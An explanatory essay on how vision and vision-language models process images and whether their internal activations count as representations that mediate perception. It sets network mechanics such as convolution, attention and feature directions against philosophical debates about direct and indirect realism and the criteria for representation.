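# Do internal representations in vision models mediate their perception of the world?

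## How a vision model turns an image into an answer

Vision models are computer programs, today almost always artificial neural networks, that take an image and produce an answer about it, such as a category label, a caption, or a reply to a typed question. Between the image and the answer, the network computes many intermediate numbers. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether people perceive the world through inner states that represent it. A version of that question applies to vision models, whose inner states researchers can record in full.

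Suppose someone photographs a white mug on a wooden table in the sun, and again in the shade, from the same spot with the same camera settings. The mug reflects 80 percent of the light that falls on it, the table reflects 20 percent, and the sun delivers five times as much light as the shade. If pixel values are proportional to light (real image files depart from this somewhat), the same mug might have a pixel value of 200 in the sun and 40 in the shade, and the table 50 and 10. A dark grey mug that reflects only 16 percent of the light would also have a value of 40 in the sun, so a pixel value of 40 isn't enough to tell which mug is on the table.

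The mug's reflectance, size and shape are distal properties, meaning properties of the object in the world. The proximal input is what reaches the sensor, which is the light on the retina for an eye and the pixel values for a model. Lighting is a nuisance variable here because it changes the input while the distal properties stay the same. Distance and viewpoint are nuisance variables too, since the mug covers fewer pixels from across the room and its handle is hidden from behind. Which variables count as nuisances depends on the question. For someone estimating the time of day, lighting is the variable to measure and the mug's reflectance is a nuisance.

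### Pixels, layers and activations

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) uses a greyscale photograph of his cat to show how many pictures are possible. It has about 1.5 million pixels with 256 possible levels each, which allows far more distinct pictures than there are atoms in the universe. No table could store an answer for every picture, so a model has to compute its answer from the pixels.

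A neural network turns an image into an answer in steps called layers. Each unit in a typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that image. A layer's activations form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. The network computes new activations for each image, but its weights stay fixed after training.

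In a convolutional neural network, a unit takes its inputs from a small neighbourhood of the image, and the network applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every location. A three-by-three filter might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Over a plain stretch of table, the terms cancel and the response is zero. Where the table ends and the mug begins, the response is 3 × (200 − 50) = 450 in the sunny picture and 3 × (40 − 10) = 90 in the shaded one. The grid of responses, called a feature map, marks the mug's left edge in both pictures, but the activation is five times smaller in the shaded one, in proportion to the light. The mug is four times as bright as the table in both pictures, so a later layer that in effect divided one brightness by the other would cancel the effect of the lighting, though the architecture does not guarantee that a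 network will learn to do this.

Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces the design of convolutional networks to cells that Hubel and Wiesel discovered in the visual cortex of cats. Some of these cells respond to a bar of light at one orientation and one place, and others respond to the same bar anywhere in a small region. Convolutional networks imitate the second kind with pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small region, so moving an edge by a pixel or so has little effect. Units deeper in the network draw on larger parts of the image as filtering and pooling repeat. The first layer typically contains edge-like filters, and later units respond to parts of objects and eventually to things like faces. A network that sorts images into a thousand categories ends in a layer of a thousand units, one per category.

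Vision transformers combine the parts of an image differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and treat the patches as a language model treats words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 196 of them. One trained matrix turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, and the network adds a further vector that marks the patch's position. Then comes self-attention. Leaving out some details, the update for patch *i* is

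new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *V* *x*ⱼ

where *V* is a trained matrix and the weights *w*ᵢⱼ, which sum to one over all patches *j*, come from comparing the vectors of patches *i* and *j*. A patch of mug can therefore take in information from a patch of table in the far corner in the very first layer, where a convolutional network would need several layers to connect them. The mixing weights also depend on the image, whereas a convolutional filter is the same for every picture.

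Convolution has an assumption about space built in. If the mug moves ten pixels to the right, its feature map shifts with it. A vision transformer has to learn nearly all such relations from examples, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this takes more data. When trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of comparable size. When trained on 14 to 300 million images, they approached or beat the best convolutional results of the time.

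### What training changes

The architecture fixes which numbers the network can combine, and training sets the weights, which usually start out random. Poldrack explains that, besides an architecture, training requires an objective function and a learning rule. For a classifier, the objective function measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct label. The usual learning rule, backpropagation, works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect this error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This repeats over the whole collection of images, usually many times.

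In ordinary training of this kind, the objective has no term for representing reflectance or ignoring the light. Training adjusts the weights towards whatever helps produce the right answers, which sometimes includes a nuisance variable. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, showed this with JPEG compression, which leaves traces in the pixels that people mostly cannot see. They gave every ImageNet category its own compression setting, recompressed a chosen share of the training images to match, and trained networks on the result. The tighter the link between category and compression, the more accurately a simple classifier could recover the compression setting from the network's activations. When the link was stronger, the same activations became worse for recognising objects in ordinary photographs, though they did well when the test images carried the matching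 compression. Training can therefore make a network more sensitive to a nuisance variable, so we cannot assume constancy just because a network recognises objects well.

### From a vision encoder to a written reply

Many systems that people now ask about pictures are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Most current models use a vision encoder, already trained on images, to supply a language model with vectors that describe the picture, according to both *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) and *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026).

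*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) gives a very simple example. An encoder *E* turns an image *x* into one vector per patch, *V* = *E*(*x*). A small network called a projector, *P*, converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words, *Z* = *P*(*V*). The language model then receives *Z* followed by the words of the question and produces the answer piece by piece. The encoder had about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and the language model, GLM-5.2, had 743 billion and could not originally process images. The team left the encoder and the language model unchanged and trained only the projector, which had 50 million parameters.

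On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images from many academic subjects, the combined system answered 56.8 percent of the questions correctly. Without the images, it still answered 42.3 percent correctly, compared with 12.2 percent for random guessing. A correct answer alone is therefore weak evidence that the system used the image.

Some recent models have no separate encoder. In the family described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), most sizes have a vision encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters. The 12-billion-parameter model replaces the encoder with a single matrix multiplication that feeds patches of 48 by 48 pixels more or less directly to the language model. Chen and colleagues found that without an encoder, the vectors for image patches change much earlier in the language model, whose first layers in effect do the processing that the encoder would have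 done.

Researchers disagree about how well encoder-free models work. Chen and colleagues extrapolate that these models will catch up with models that have encoders at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training. Brown and colleagues trained with budgets up to almost three times that and found that encoder-free models were still worse at answering questions about images, even after enlarging the language model by as many parameters as the encoder would have had. One team measured prediction error on text and the other measured benchmark accuracy, and they used different kinds of language model, so both results may be correct. For anyone looking for perceptual states, this means only that where to look depends on the model's design.

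In the system of Lee and colleagues, much of the processing that distinguishes objects from background happened before the language model. A simple classifier could tell object patches from background patches at the projector's output with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's 78 layers raised that score by at most 0.03.

### Features as directions

A feature is something in the network whose value varies with a property that people can describe, such as the presence of an edge or a dog. The simplest candidate is a single unit, but units often respond to several unrelated things. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), which studies vision encoders, therefore defines a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If a layer has *n* units, its activations for an image form a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a direction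 in that space is a particular mixture of units. To get a feature's value, one multiplies each activation by the matching component of the direction and adds up the products.

Superposition is the leading explanation for why networks spread a feature over many units. Networks need more features than they have units, and they can fit them in if only a few are active at a time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the idea with five features in a layer of just two units, their directions spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon. Suppose two neighbouring features are active at strength 1. Reading along each of the five directions gives about 1.31 for both active features and negative values for the other three, so discarding the negatives identifies the right pair. If the two active features are not neighbours, the reading is only 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for the inactive feature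 between them. The scheme works as long as such errors are rare, which is easier with thousands of dimensions than with two. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes, however, that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

Directions matter for the mug because one vector can hold a component that stays put beside others that move. Imagine a layer of two units in which the direction (0.6, 0.8) carries the whiteness of the surface and the direction (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it, carries the strength of the light. Give the mug a whiteness of 5, the sun a strength of 10 and the shade a strength of 5, in arbitrary units:

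| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value along the whiteness direction | Value along the light direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mug in sun | 11 | −2 | 5 | 10 |
| Mug in shade | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Both units change, and so does the whole vector. Something in this layer is still stable, but checking the units one at a time would not reveal it.

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, call this arrangement factorization and distinguish it from one in which the network discards the information about the light. Real encoders don't separate information as cleanly as the table does. Stojnić and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recover compression settings and camera details, at rates well above chance, from activations that work well for recognising objects. These traces also affected object recognition,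 since its accuracy changed when the team varied which images shared a compression setting.

### Three claims to keep apart

To say that a vision model perceives the mug by way of internal representations is to say several things at once. They come apart into three claims:

1. Stability: some features keep nearly the same value when the light, the distance or the viewpoint changes and the object does not.
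2. Representation: those features stand for something in the world, such as the reflectance of the mug.
3. Dependence: the model's responses to the world depend on those features.

A broken unit that outputs zero for every image is perfectly stable but represents nothing. A feature might track the mug's reflectance in every light while the later layers give it no weight. The answer "white" would then come from something else, perhaps from most mugs in the training pictures being white. A model might also depend heavily on a feature that changes with the light, and so output "grey mug" in the shade.

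Lee and colleagues changed the brightness of the MMMU-Pro images for a related model, GLM-5.3. They found no clear overall loss of accuracy for moderate changes, though a twelvefold increase in brightness lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points. The steady accuracy under moderate changes could come from features that stay the same, from later layers that compensate for features that change, or from questions that never required fine judgements of brightness. Behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right. On a different test, which asks models to compare how much light surfaces reflect, GLM-5.2 scored 14.1 points lower with the images than without them, so the images clearly affected its answers.

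"Perception" here means a functional capacity. A system perceives the mug if it takes in light or pixel values from the mug and produces responses that fit it. A system could have this capacity without being conscious of anything.

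## Three things that mediation can mean

The claim that internal representations mediate a model's perception could mean three things. The first is that the mug affects the model's answer through some internal state. The second is that this state also stands for something about the mug and guides the answer for that reason. The third is that the model is aware of something inside itself, and of the mug only through that. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others, or none at all.

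Causal mediation requires the least of the three and is common in nature. An effect passes through an intermediate state, so holding that state fixed would block the effect, or the part of it that passes through that state. When sunlight warms a black mug and melts the chocolate inside, the mug's temperature mediates the sun's effect on the chocolate. Ice water around the mug would stop the melting. But the temperature doesn't represent the sun. If a hairdryer warmed the mug instead, the chocolate would still melt, and the temperature wouldn't be misrepresenting the source of the heat.

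Representational mediation also requires that the state stand for something and that the rest of the system use it that way. Imagine a robot that puts white mugs on the top shelf and grey ones on the bottom shelf. Its vision network has a feature like the whiteness direction described earlier. The feature has a value of 5 for the white mug in both sun and shade, and the arm goes to the top shelf when the value is high. If an unusual lamp raised a grey mug's value to 5, the arm would put the mug on the wrong shelf because the feature had the wrong value for it. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a state to stand for something, but the possibility of this kind of error is a useful sign that it does. The warm mug example has no comparable possibility of error.

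In mediation by awareness, by contrast, a perceiver is aware of one thing by being aware of another. A parent watching a sleeping child on a baby monitor sees the child by seeing a picture on a screen, and can also notice that the picture is grainy or has a green tint. For the robot to perceive the mug in this way, it would have to be aware of the mug by being aware of the value 5 or of some inner picture. Nothing in the description of the robot implies such awareness, and the value moves the arm without anyone looking at it.

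### Direct realism, indirect realism and the tilted coin

Indirect realists think that all seeing resembles watching the baby monitor. They hold that people see physical objects by being aware of something else, such as mental images or "sense-data", which the objects cause in them. Russell held a view of this kind, and philosophers often trace the modern version to Locke. Lee (2024) defends a recent version in *A Theory of Sense-Data*, arguing that to have a perceptual experience is to be acquainted with private items that have all the properties they appear to have. Lee compares these items to pictures inside one's head.

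Direct realists agree that physical objects exist independently of anyone's perceiving them, but deny that people perceive them by being aware of something else. "Direct" here rules out only mediation by awareness. (The psychologist Gibson used "direct perception" for the more radical view that vision does not need internal representations at all.)

The traditional case for indirect realism is the argument from illusion. Suppose a round coin lies on a table and someone looks at it from a low angle, so that its outline on the retina is an ellipse half as high as it is wide. Adapted to this coin, the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) goes like this:

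1. Something looks elliptical to the viewer.
2. Whenever something looks elliptical to a viewer, the viewer is directly aware of something that really is elliptical.
3. The coin is round.
4. So the elliptical thing that the viewer is aware of is not the coin.
5. So the viewer is not directly aware of the coin.
6. Seeing the coin at a slant and seeing it face on are experiences of the same kind, and the same account must apply to both.
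7. So the viewer is never directly aware of the coin, and the same goes for every other physical object.

Premise 2 is the most controversial step, and is an instance of what Robinson calls the Phenomenal Principle. Broad defended it in 1923 with the example of a penny that looks elliptical. He thought it would be very hard to explain why the penny looks elliptical and not, say, square if there were nothing elliptical before the viewer's mind. Price found the principle obvious, at least for colour. When a table looked brown to him, he thought it plain that he was acquainted with an actual instance of brownness.

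Line 4 follows from the lines before it by Leibniz's Law, which implies that if one thing is elliptical and another is not, they are two different things. The usual support for premise 6 is continuity. If someone gradually tips the coin up, the ellipse widens into a circle, and there is no point at which one kind of experience replaces another.

But line 5 does not follow from line 4. As French and Walters pointed out in 2018, someone can be directly aware of an elliptical thing that isn't the coin and also be directly aware of the coin. The argument needs a further premise, that direct awareness of the elliptical thing excludes direct awareness of the coin. Someone who doubts the conclusion has no clear reason to grant this premise.

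A related argument starts from hallucination and does not need the Phenomenal Principle. Someone who hallucinates a coin when no coin is there is plainly not aware of a coin. The argument then depends on whether a perfect hallucination and ordinary seeing are the same kind of experience.

### Two ways to be a direct realist

Naive realists and intentionalists both reject premise 2, and they replace it with different accounts of what experience is.

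For naive realists, the coin is literally part of the experience of seeing it. French and Phillips (2023), in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science*, compare this to a car crashing into a wall. The car is a constituent of the crash, and that crash couldn't have happened without it. One objection is that the round coin should then look the same from above and from the side, since it is a constituent of both experiences. French and Phillips discuss this objection using a red car that looks orange under a street lamp. They answer that the character of an experience depends both on the objects in it and on how the viewer is acquainted with them, which differs between street lighting and daylight.

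This is a good answer for the coin. Someone who knows the coin's shape and the viewer's position can use geometry to work out why it looks elliptical, without positing a second, elliptical object. Hallucination is harder for naive realists, because there is no coin to be a constituent of the experience. Many of them respond by denying that hallucinating and seeing are fundamentally the same kind of experience, even when the person can't tell which is happening. Austin's example was a bar of soap that looks just like a lemon but is a different kind of thing. French and Phillips claim only that naive realism survives the objection if this response is available, and they accept that someone may yet make a case that the two experiences are of the same kind.

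Intentionalists, also called representationalists, hold that the experience consists in representing the coin. A representation can be wrong, as when a map shows a bridge that doesn't exist, and the mistake doesn't require a second, private bridge for the map to be about. Likewise, if the viewer's experience represents the coin as elliptical, the experience is inaccurate, but nothing elliptical has to exist. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article makes the same reply to Price, that the table may provide an appearance of brownness without an instance of it.

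This reply relies on the distinction between a vehicle, the physical or computational state that represents, and its content, what it represents. In *Nature's Providence*, Klaassen describes this as the difference between a symbol and its meaning, and notes that when people examine their own thoughts, they seem to find the contents and not the vehicles. A vehicle need not have the properties it represents. The number 5 in the robot's network isn't white, and a pattern of brain activity that represents an ellipse needn't be elliptical. So for an intentionalist, the viewer sees the coin with the help of a representation but doesn't see the representation. Similarly, Hill notes in *Perceptual Experience* (2022) that an apple tree projects images onto a viewer's retinas, but the viewer sees the tree and not the images.

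Intentionalists accept representational mediation but reject mediation by awareness. Naive realists can accept much of the same science, although Burge thinks their view conflicts with it. French and Phillips accept that the visual system computes distal causes from proximal inputs, and that vision scientists can call the results representations. They insist only that these representations belong to the processing that causes and underlies experience, and are not what experience consists in. Finding representations in a brain or a network would therefore not be evidence for indirect realism, since intentionalists and naive realists, who are both direct realists, can expect to find them too.

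### Smith's argument from constancy

Premise 1 is also open to question. Many people would say that a coin on a table looks round and that they are seeing it at a slant. Hume's version of the argument, which French and Phillips quote, has the same weakness. He wrote that a table seems to shrink as we move away while the real table does not change, and concluded that only an image of the table was ever present to the mind. But a table across the room normally looks like a table of ordinary size that is further away.

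A. D. Smith built a defence of direct realism on this observation in *The Problem of Perception* (2002). He accepts that sensations exist and change, and even that they really have sensory qualities. This seems to imply that whenever we perceive, we must be aware of the sensations themselves, so he has to show how a sensation can be part of perceiving without being the thing perceived.

When someone slides the coin across the table towards the viewer, the visual sensation takes up more and more of the visual field, but what the viewer is aware of looks like a coin of constant size coming closer. Sense-datum theorists such as Lee accept that sense-data have all the properties they appear to have. So if the immediate object of awareness is a sense-datum, it is constant in size, because it appears to be. The sensation is not constant in size, so it is not the immediate object of awareness. Like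 the argument from illusion, this argument uses Leibniz's Law, but it distinguishes the object of awareness from the sensation instead of from the coin.

Smith holds that constancy characterises what we are aware of in the most basic sense, before any judgement. He rejects the obvious response that the viewer is aware of a growing patch and then judges that it must be an approaching coin. Meadows (2013), in *On A. D. Smith's Constancy Based Defence of Direct Realism*, lists three features that, on Smith's theory, can turn mere sensation into perception of an object. Things appear laid out in three dimensions, they appear to keep their positions as the perceiver moves, and they resist when the perceiver pushes them. An after-image, such as the spot that lingers after a camera flash, is a mere sensation because moving around does not reveal it as an object with its own place.

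Siegel objected that nothing in this rules out sense-data with these features. A private mental object might be three-dimensional and keep its apparent size and position as the viewer moves. An indirect realist who held this would have to stop identifying sense-data with the changing sensations, so the argument two paragraphs back would no longer apply to the view. Smith replied partly with detailed objections to such theories and partly by pointing out that he doesn't need to refute them. The argument from illusion was supposed to force us to accept sense-data. If there's an equally plausible account on which sensations are not objects of awareness, the argument fails, even if sense-data remain possible.

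Meadows accepts that reply but raises a different objection. He grants that the constancies characterise whatever we are immediately aware of, and asks whether that thing could still differ from the physical object. When he first wore glasses for his astigmatism, objects coming towards him seemed to leap closer as they crossed the rim of the lenses, and he would have missed if he had tried to catch them there. One can imagine a creature whose whole visual field is like this, three-dimensional and stable but systematically wrong. What the creature is immediately aware of would then have properties that the physical object lacks, so by Leibniz's Law they would be two different things.

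This shows that constancy does not guarantee accuracy, but it is less convincing as a refutation of direct realism. If a ball two metres away appears to be one metre away, we can conclude that something is one metre away only by assuming the Phenomenal Principle again, this time for distance. An intentionalist would say that the creature is aware of the ball and misrepresents where it is.

Smith's argument starts from how the coin appears to someone who is conscious of it. The robot's whiteness feature has a similar structure, since it stays the same while the pixel values change. But it doesn't supply Smith's premise, because we can't infer from it how the mug appears to the network, or whether it appears to the network at all.

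### Do later layers see only earlier layers?

A tempting argument for indirect realism about vision models starts from their architecture. Layer 12 of a network, for example, receives only the activations of layer 11. The argument concludes that the later layers see only the earlier ones, so the model never perceives an object such as a mug.

The premise is roughly right as a claim about causal mediation, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In a simple chain of layers, every effect of the mug on layer 12 passes through layer 11. Many networks also have connections that skip layers, but these carry activations too. In people, a coin likewise affects the visual cortex only through signals from the eyes. If an intermediate cause were enough to prevent perception, nobody would perceive anything at a distance, since light has to travel from the object to the eye.

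The conclusion needs mediation by awareness. It treats layer 11 as a scene and layer 12 as someone looking at it, like the parent with the baby monitor. Dennett called this picture the Cartesian Theatre. Locke comes close to it when he describes the nerves as conduits that carry sensory messages to the mind's "presence room", the room where a monarch received visitors. But the viewer in the theatre would also need to perceive the show. If that takes another inner show, that show needs its own viewer, and so on without end. If the viewer can use the show without another one, then using an inner state doesn't require viewing it, and there was no reason to put a viewer in the theatre.

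Layer 12 only does arithmetic on the activations of layer 11. When engineers say that one image patch in a transformer "attends to" another, they mean the weight that the second patch's vector gets in a sum. If anything perceives the mug, in the functional sense, it is the whole system and not a single layer, just as nobody expects one part of the visual cortex to see the coin by itself.

Layer 12 carries information about layer 11, but this doesn't show that it represents layer 11 instead of the mug. It also carries information about the pixels and the mug, because a late event in a causal chain generally carries information about the earlier ones. Hill uses this to argue that information alone can't explain what a perceptual state represents. The experience of seeing a tree carries information about the images on the retinas too, yet it is an experience of the tree. A painting of the tree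 likewise depicts the tree, not the intermediate events that led to the painting. Working out what layer 12 represents therefore takes more than tracing its inputs.

Earlier layers limit what later layers can distinguish, just as a colour-blind eye limits what the brain can do with colour. If layer 11 produced exactly the same activations for a white mug in the shade and a grey mug in the sun, and no connection skipped that layer, no later layer could tell the mugs apart. But this limit is no reason to think that anyone is looking at the activations.

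### Why the inner picture is so tempting

Philosophers on both sides have usually assumed that direct realism is common sense, and many direct realists count this in their favour. Meadows, for instance, mentions closeness to ordinary thinking as one way to break a tie between the two views. Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt tested the assumption, and their results suggest that ordinary thinking also includes the idea of an inner picture.

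For Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2026), in *Direct or Indirect Realism*, 500 people in Britain rated their agreement with 48 statements about everyday seeing, such as whether someone who looks at a tomato sees a mental image of it and not just the tomato. A second study gave 319 people a shorter list. The team then sorted participants by whether their average agreement with the direct and the indirect statements was above the middle of a seven-point scale:

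| Average agreement above the midpoint | 500 participants | 319 participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct statements only | 43% | 31% |
| Indirect statements only | 34% | 24% |
| Both | 13% | 23% |
| Neither | 9% | 22% |

With other ways of sorting, as many as 26 percent agreed with both the direct and the indirect statements. The team calls these people "torn souls", and most of them recognised when asked that the two kinds of statement were incompatible. The direct and indirect categories are broader than mediation by awareness, since some statements were about whether viewers consciously work out what an object is, or know only what it looks like.

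People may answer such questions without already having a view, so the team repeated the questionnaire about four weeks later. The two sets of ratings for each group of statements correlated at 0.60 to 0.75. In a test with about 60 people, those who agreed more with indirect realism also tended to be less confident that they could rule out being a brain in a vat, as one would expect if they were reasoning from that view. Contrary to the team's prediction, however, their views made no detectable difference to whether they would say that a man hallucinating a tiger "sees" a tiger.

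Among lay people, direct and indirect realism look more like two pre-scientific pictures side by side than like a naive theory being displaced by a diluted scientific one. Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2025), in *Scientific or Naïve*, asked 196 people without university training in natural science, psychology or philosophy how scientifically accurate they found statements of the two views. Each core statement, about whether people see objects or mental images, struck fewer than half of them as accurate, with a high of 46 percent for a direct realist statement and 41 percent for an indirect one. Under a third credited indirect realism, but not direct realism, with scientific accuracy. So neither the intuition that a network must be looking at its own activations nor the opposite intuition deserves much weight as evidence.

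### Representation without awareness

Mediation by awareness requires a conscious subject, because indirect realists take awareness of a sense-datum to be a conscious experience. For Lee, sense-data constitute what an experience is like for the person having it. If there is nothing it is like to be a particular vision model, the model isn't aware of inner pictures and so can't perceive the mug by being aware of them. One could define awareness more broadly, as the ability to report and use information. A model that could report its own activations might then count as aware of them, but it would perceive the mug through that awareness only if its responses to the mug depended on it. Even if a model were conscious, indirect realism might not be true of it, because it might be aware of the mug directly.

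Representational mediation has no such presupposition, and human vision shows that one can occur without the other. The two eyes receive slightly different images, and the visual system uses the differences to work out depth. People see the depth but are not normally aware of the differences. Blindsight is a more dramatic example. People with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they often do much better than chance when asked to guess where something is or which way it is moving. Many researchers regard this as perception without consciousness. Phillips has argued that it is degraded conscious vision that patients are reluctant to report as seeing, and the question is still open. Even if he is right, depth perception still shows that the visual system can use internal states that people aren't aware of.

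Representation also plays only a partial role in the main attempt to assess AI systems for consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived fourteen indicator properties from scientific theories of consciousness. Several involve perceptual representations, always with further requirements. One indicator, from recurrent processing theory, is that the system forms organised, integrated perceptual representations, but the theory also calls for processing that feeds back on itself, which an ordinary convolutional classifier lacks. Another, from higher-order theories, is that the system monitors its perceptual representations and distinguishes reliable ones from noise. A third, from global workspace theory, is that information becomes available to many specialised parts of the system at once.

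So a network could represent the whiteness of every mug correctly and still lack most of the indicators. Butlin, Long and colleagues judged that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, though they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. Their 2025 update, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, treats the indicators as reasons to raise or lower one's confidence that a system is conscious, rather than as a pass-fail test.

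## When an internal state counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any vector inside a network a representation. In that usage, layer 11 represents a mug simply because the network computed the layer's activations from a picture of one. Philosophers of cognitive science usually reserve the word for a state that stands for something, can be incorrect, and helps explain what the system does. People who disagree about whether vision models have representations may just be applying different standards.

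### Information, usefulness, format and use

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort these standards by four aspects of an internal state:

- It carries information if it depends statistically on something, such as the whiteness of a mug.
- The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls is irrelevant, unless the rat could climb out.
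- The format is usable if the rest of the system can get at the information. Signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them a good deal further before the object's identity is easy to read off.
- The system actually uses the state if the state makes a difference to later processing or behaviour.

A state can have some of these aspects without the others. Baker and colleagues give the example of a convolutional network that learns only to name objects. Its middle layers contain each object's pose in an easily readable, usable format, even though pose isn't useful for that task.

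They then describe three levels at which researchers work. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it, so heart rate represents excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight. This is enough for many purposes in computer science, such as comparing the mathematical properties of layers. But it also makes causes represent their effects, and it gives one state many contents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one would represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, all at once. Oddly, the raw pixels given to a vision model would also represent the mug's reflectance at least as well as any later layer does, because processing can't add information about the scene.

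Level 2 requires an internal state to have useful information, a usable format, or both. Layers can help meet this requirement by making information more usable, even though they can't create it. For example, a feature that keeps its value when the light changes is in a convenient format because later layers don't have to correct for the light. But researchers have to assume what the system's tasks are and what its later stages can decode. Two teams with different assumptions can reach different verdicts, and level 2 provides no way to decide which is right. The system also might not use a state that meets the requirement.

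At Level 3, a state represents something only if the system uses that state. The fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces, is a strong candidate. Electrical stimulation of it makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition. But Level 3 excludes information that a system has stored and can't use yet, such as a foreign phrase memorised by sound. It also doesn't settle what a state represents. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives it to snap at prey, but they still debate whether that part represents food or small moving objects.

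Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and think each suits different research. At a conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster which level they used when thinking about representation and which they used in their publications. Some used a lower level in their publications than in their thinking, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was informal, but the result fits the fact that it is much easier to show that a state carries information than that a system uses it.

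### Why correlation leaves no room for error

Level 1 doesn't account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where the object is, but its states carry as much information as they did without the glasses.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a mug is equally often on the left and on the right, and an internal state takes the value L or R. The information that the state carries about the mug's side is

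information = uncertainty about the side − uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the state

Without the glasses, the mug is always on the left when the state is L, so the state reduces the uncertainty about the mug's position from one bit to zero and carries one bit of information. With the glasses, the mug is always on the right when the state is L, and the state still carries one bit. An unreliable state carries about 0.53 bits if L and R each match the mug's position nine times in ten, and the same amount if they each match it only one time in ten. A correlation can be strong or weak, but it doesn't determine whether the state is mistaken on a particular occasion.

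Looking at what a state correlates with doesn't explain how it can be wrong either. People often see faces in electrical outlets. If the fusiform face area responded to faces and outlets in exactly the same way, its activity would correlate best with "face or outlet", so by that standard its response to an outlet would be correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The response becomes an error once we say that the region's task is to recognise other people, but then the standard comes from the task, not the correlation.

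### Ramsey's challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argued that anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain what it does as a representation. Describing its causes and effects is not enough, since every part of a mechanism has causes and effects. Poldrack gives the example of beta cells in the pancreas, which respond reliably to blood sugar with electrical activity much like that of neurons, and release insulin. Few philosophers would say that these cells represent blood sugar the way thoughts represent things. They are "receptors", and a causal explanation of them seems complete without mentioning representation.

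The mug-sorting robot seems open to the same objection. A high whiteness value sends the arm up, which explains why the arm moved, but not why the robot sorts mugs correctly in both sun and shade and misplaces a grey one under an unusual lamp. Success and failure depend on how the arm's movements relate to the mugs, so an explanation has to mention that the feature normally matches the mug's whiteness and that it didn't under the lamp. Shea, whose work many of these authors draw on, defends representation on roughly these grounds, arguing that whether a system represents the world correctly or misrepresents it helps explain whether it succeeds or fails.

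Structural accounts instead say that a state represents in the way a map does. Relations among its parts mirror relations among the things it represents, and the system relies on the match. If two villages have swapped places on a map, a walker who follows it will get lost looking for those villages but not others. The resemblance therefore helps explain the walker's errors in a way that a mere trigger could not. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* presents such an account as a set of sufficient conditions, which leaves room for other ways of representing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends structural theories to researchers who study networks, as an alternative to theories based on information.

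### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the philosophers' requirements into criteria for network activations. She wrote about language models but meant the criteria to apply to neural networks widely. She divides a system into an upstream part, which turns an input into a vector of activations, and a downstream part, which turns the vector into an output. In a vision-language model, the encoder could be upstream and the language model downstream. The activations represent a property if three conditions hold:

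1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

The information belongs to the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs, because a single vector, like a single thermometer reading, doesn't correlate with anything. Researchers usually use probes to test whether the information is present and interventions to test whether the model uses it.

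Harding spells out the third condition, which sounds circular on its own. A representation is incorrect if it leads the downstream part, working in its usual way, to treat the input as having a property that it lacks. She imagines a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense only if something in the model could incorrectly represent a word as a verb. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same idea to a network that almost always compares two inputs correctly. When the network treats two different inputs as the same, that misrepresentation may help explain its wrong answer.

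An internal state can misrepresent because the upstream part malfunctions, or because that part works normally in misleading conditions, as with the grey mug under the unusual lamp. Harding notes that some philosophers would not count the second kind of case as misrepresentation.

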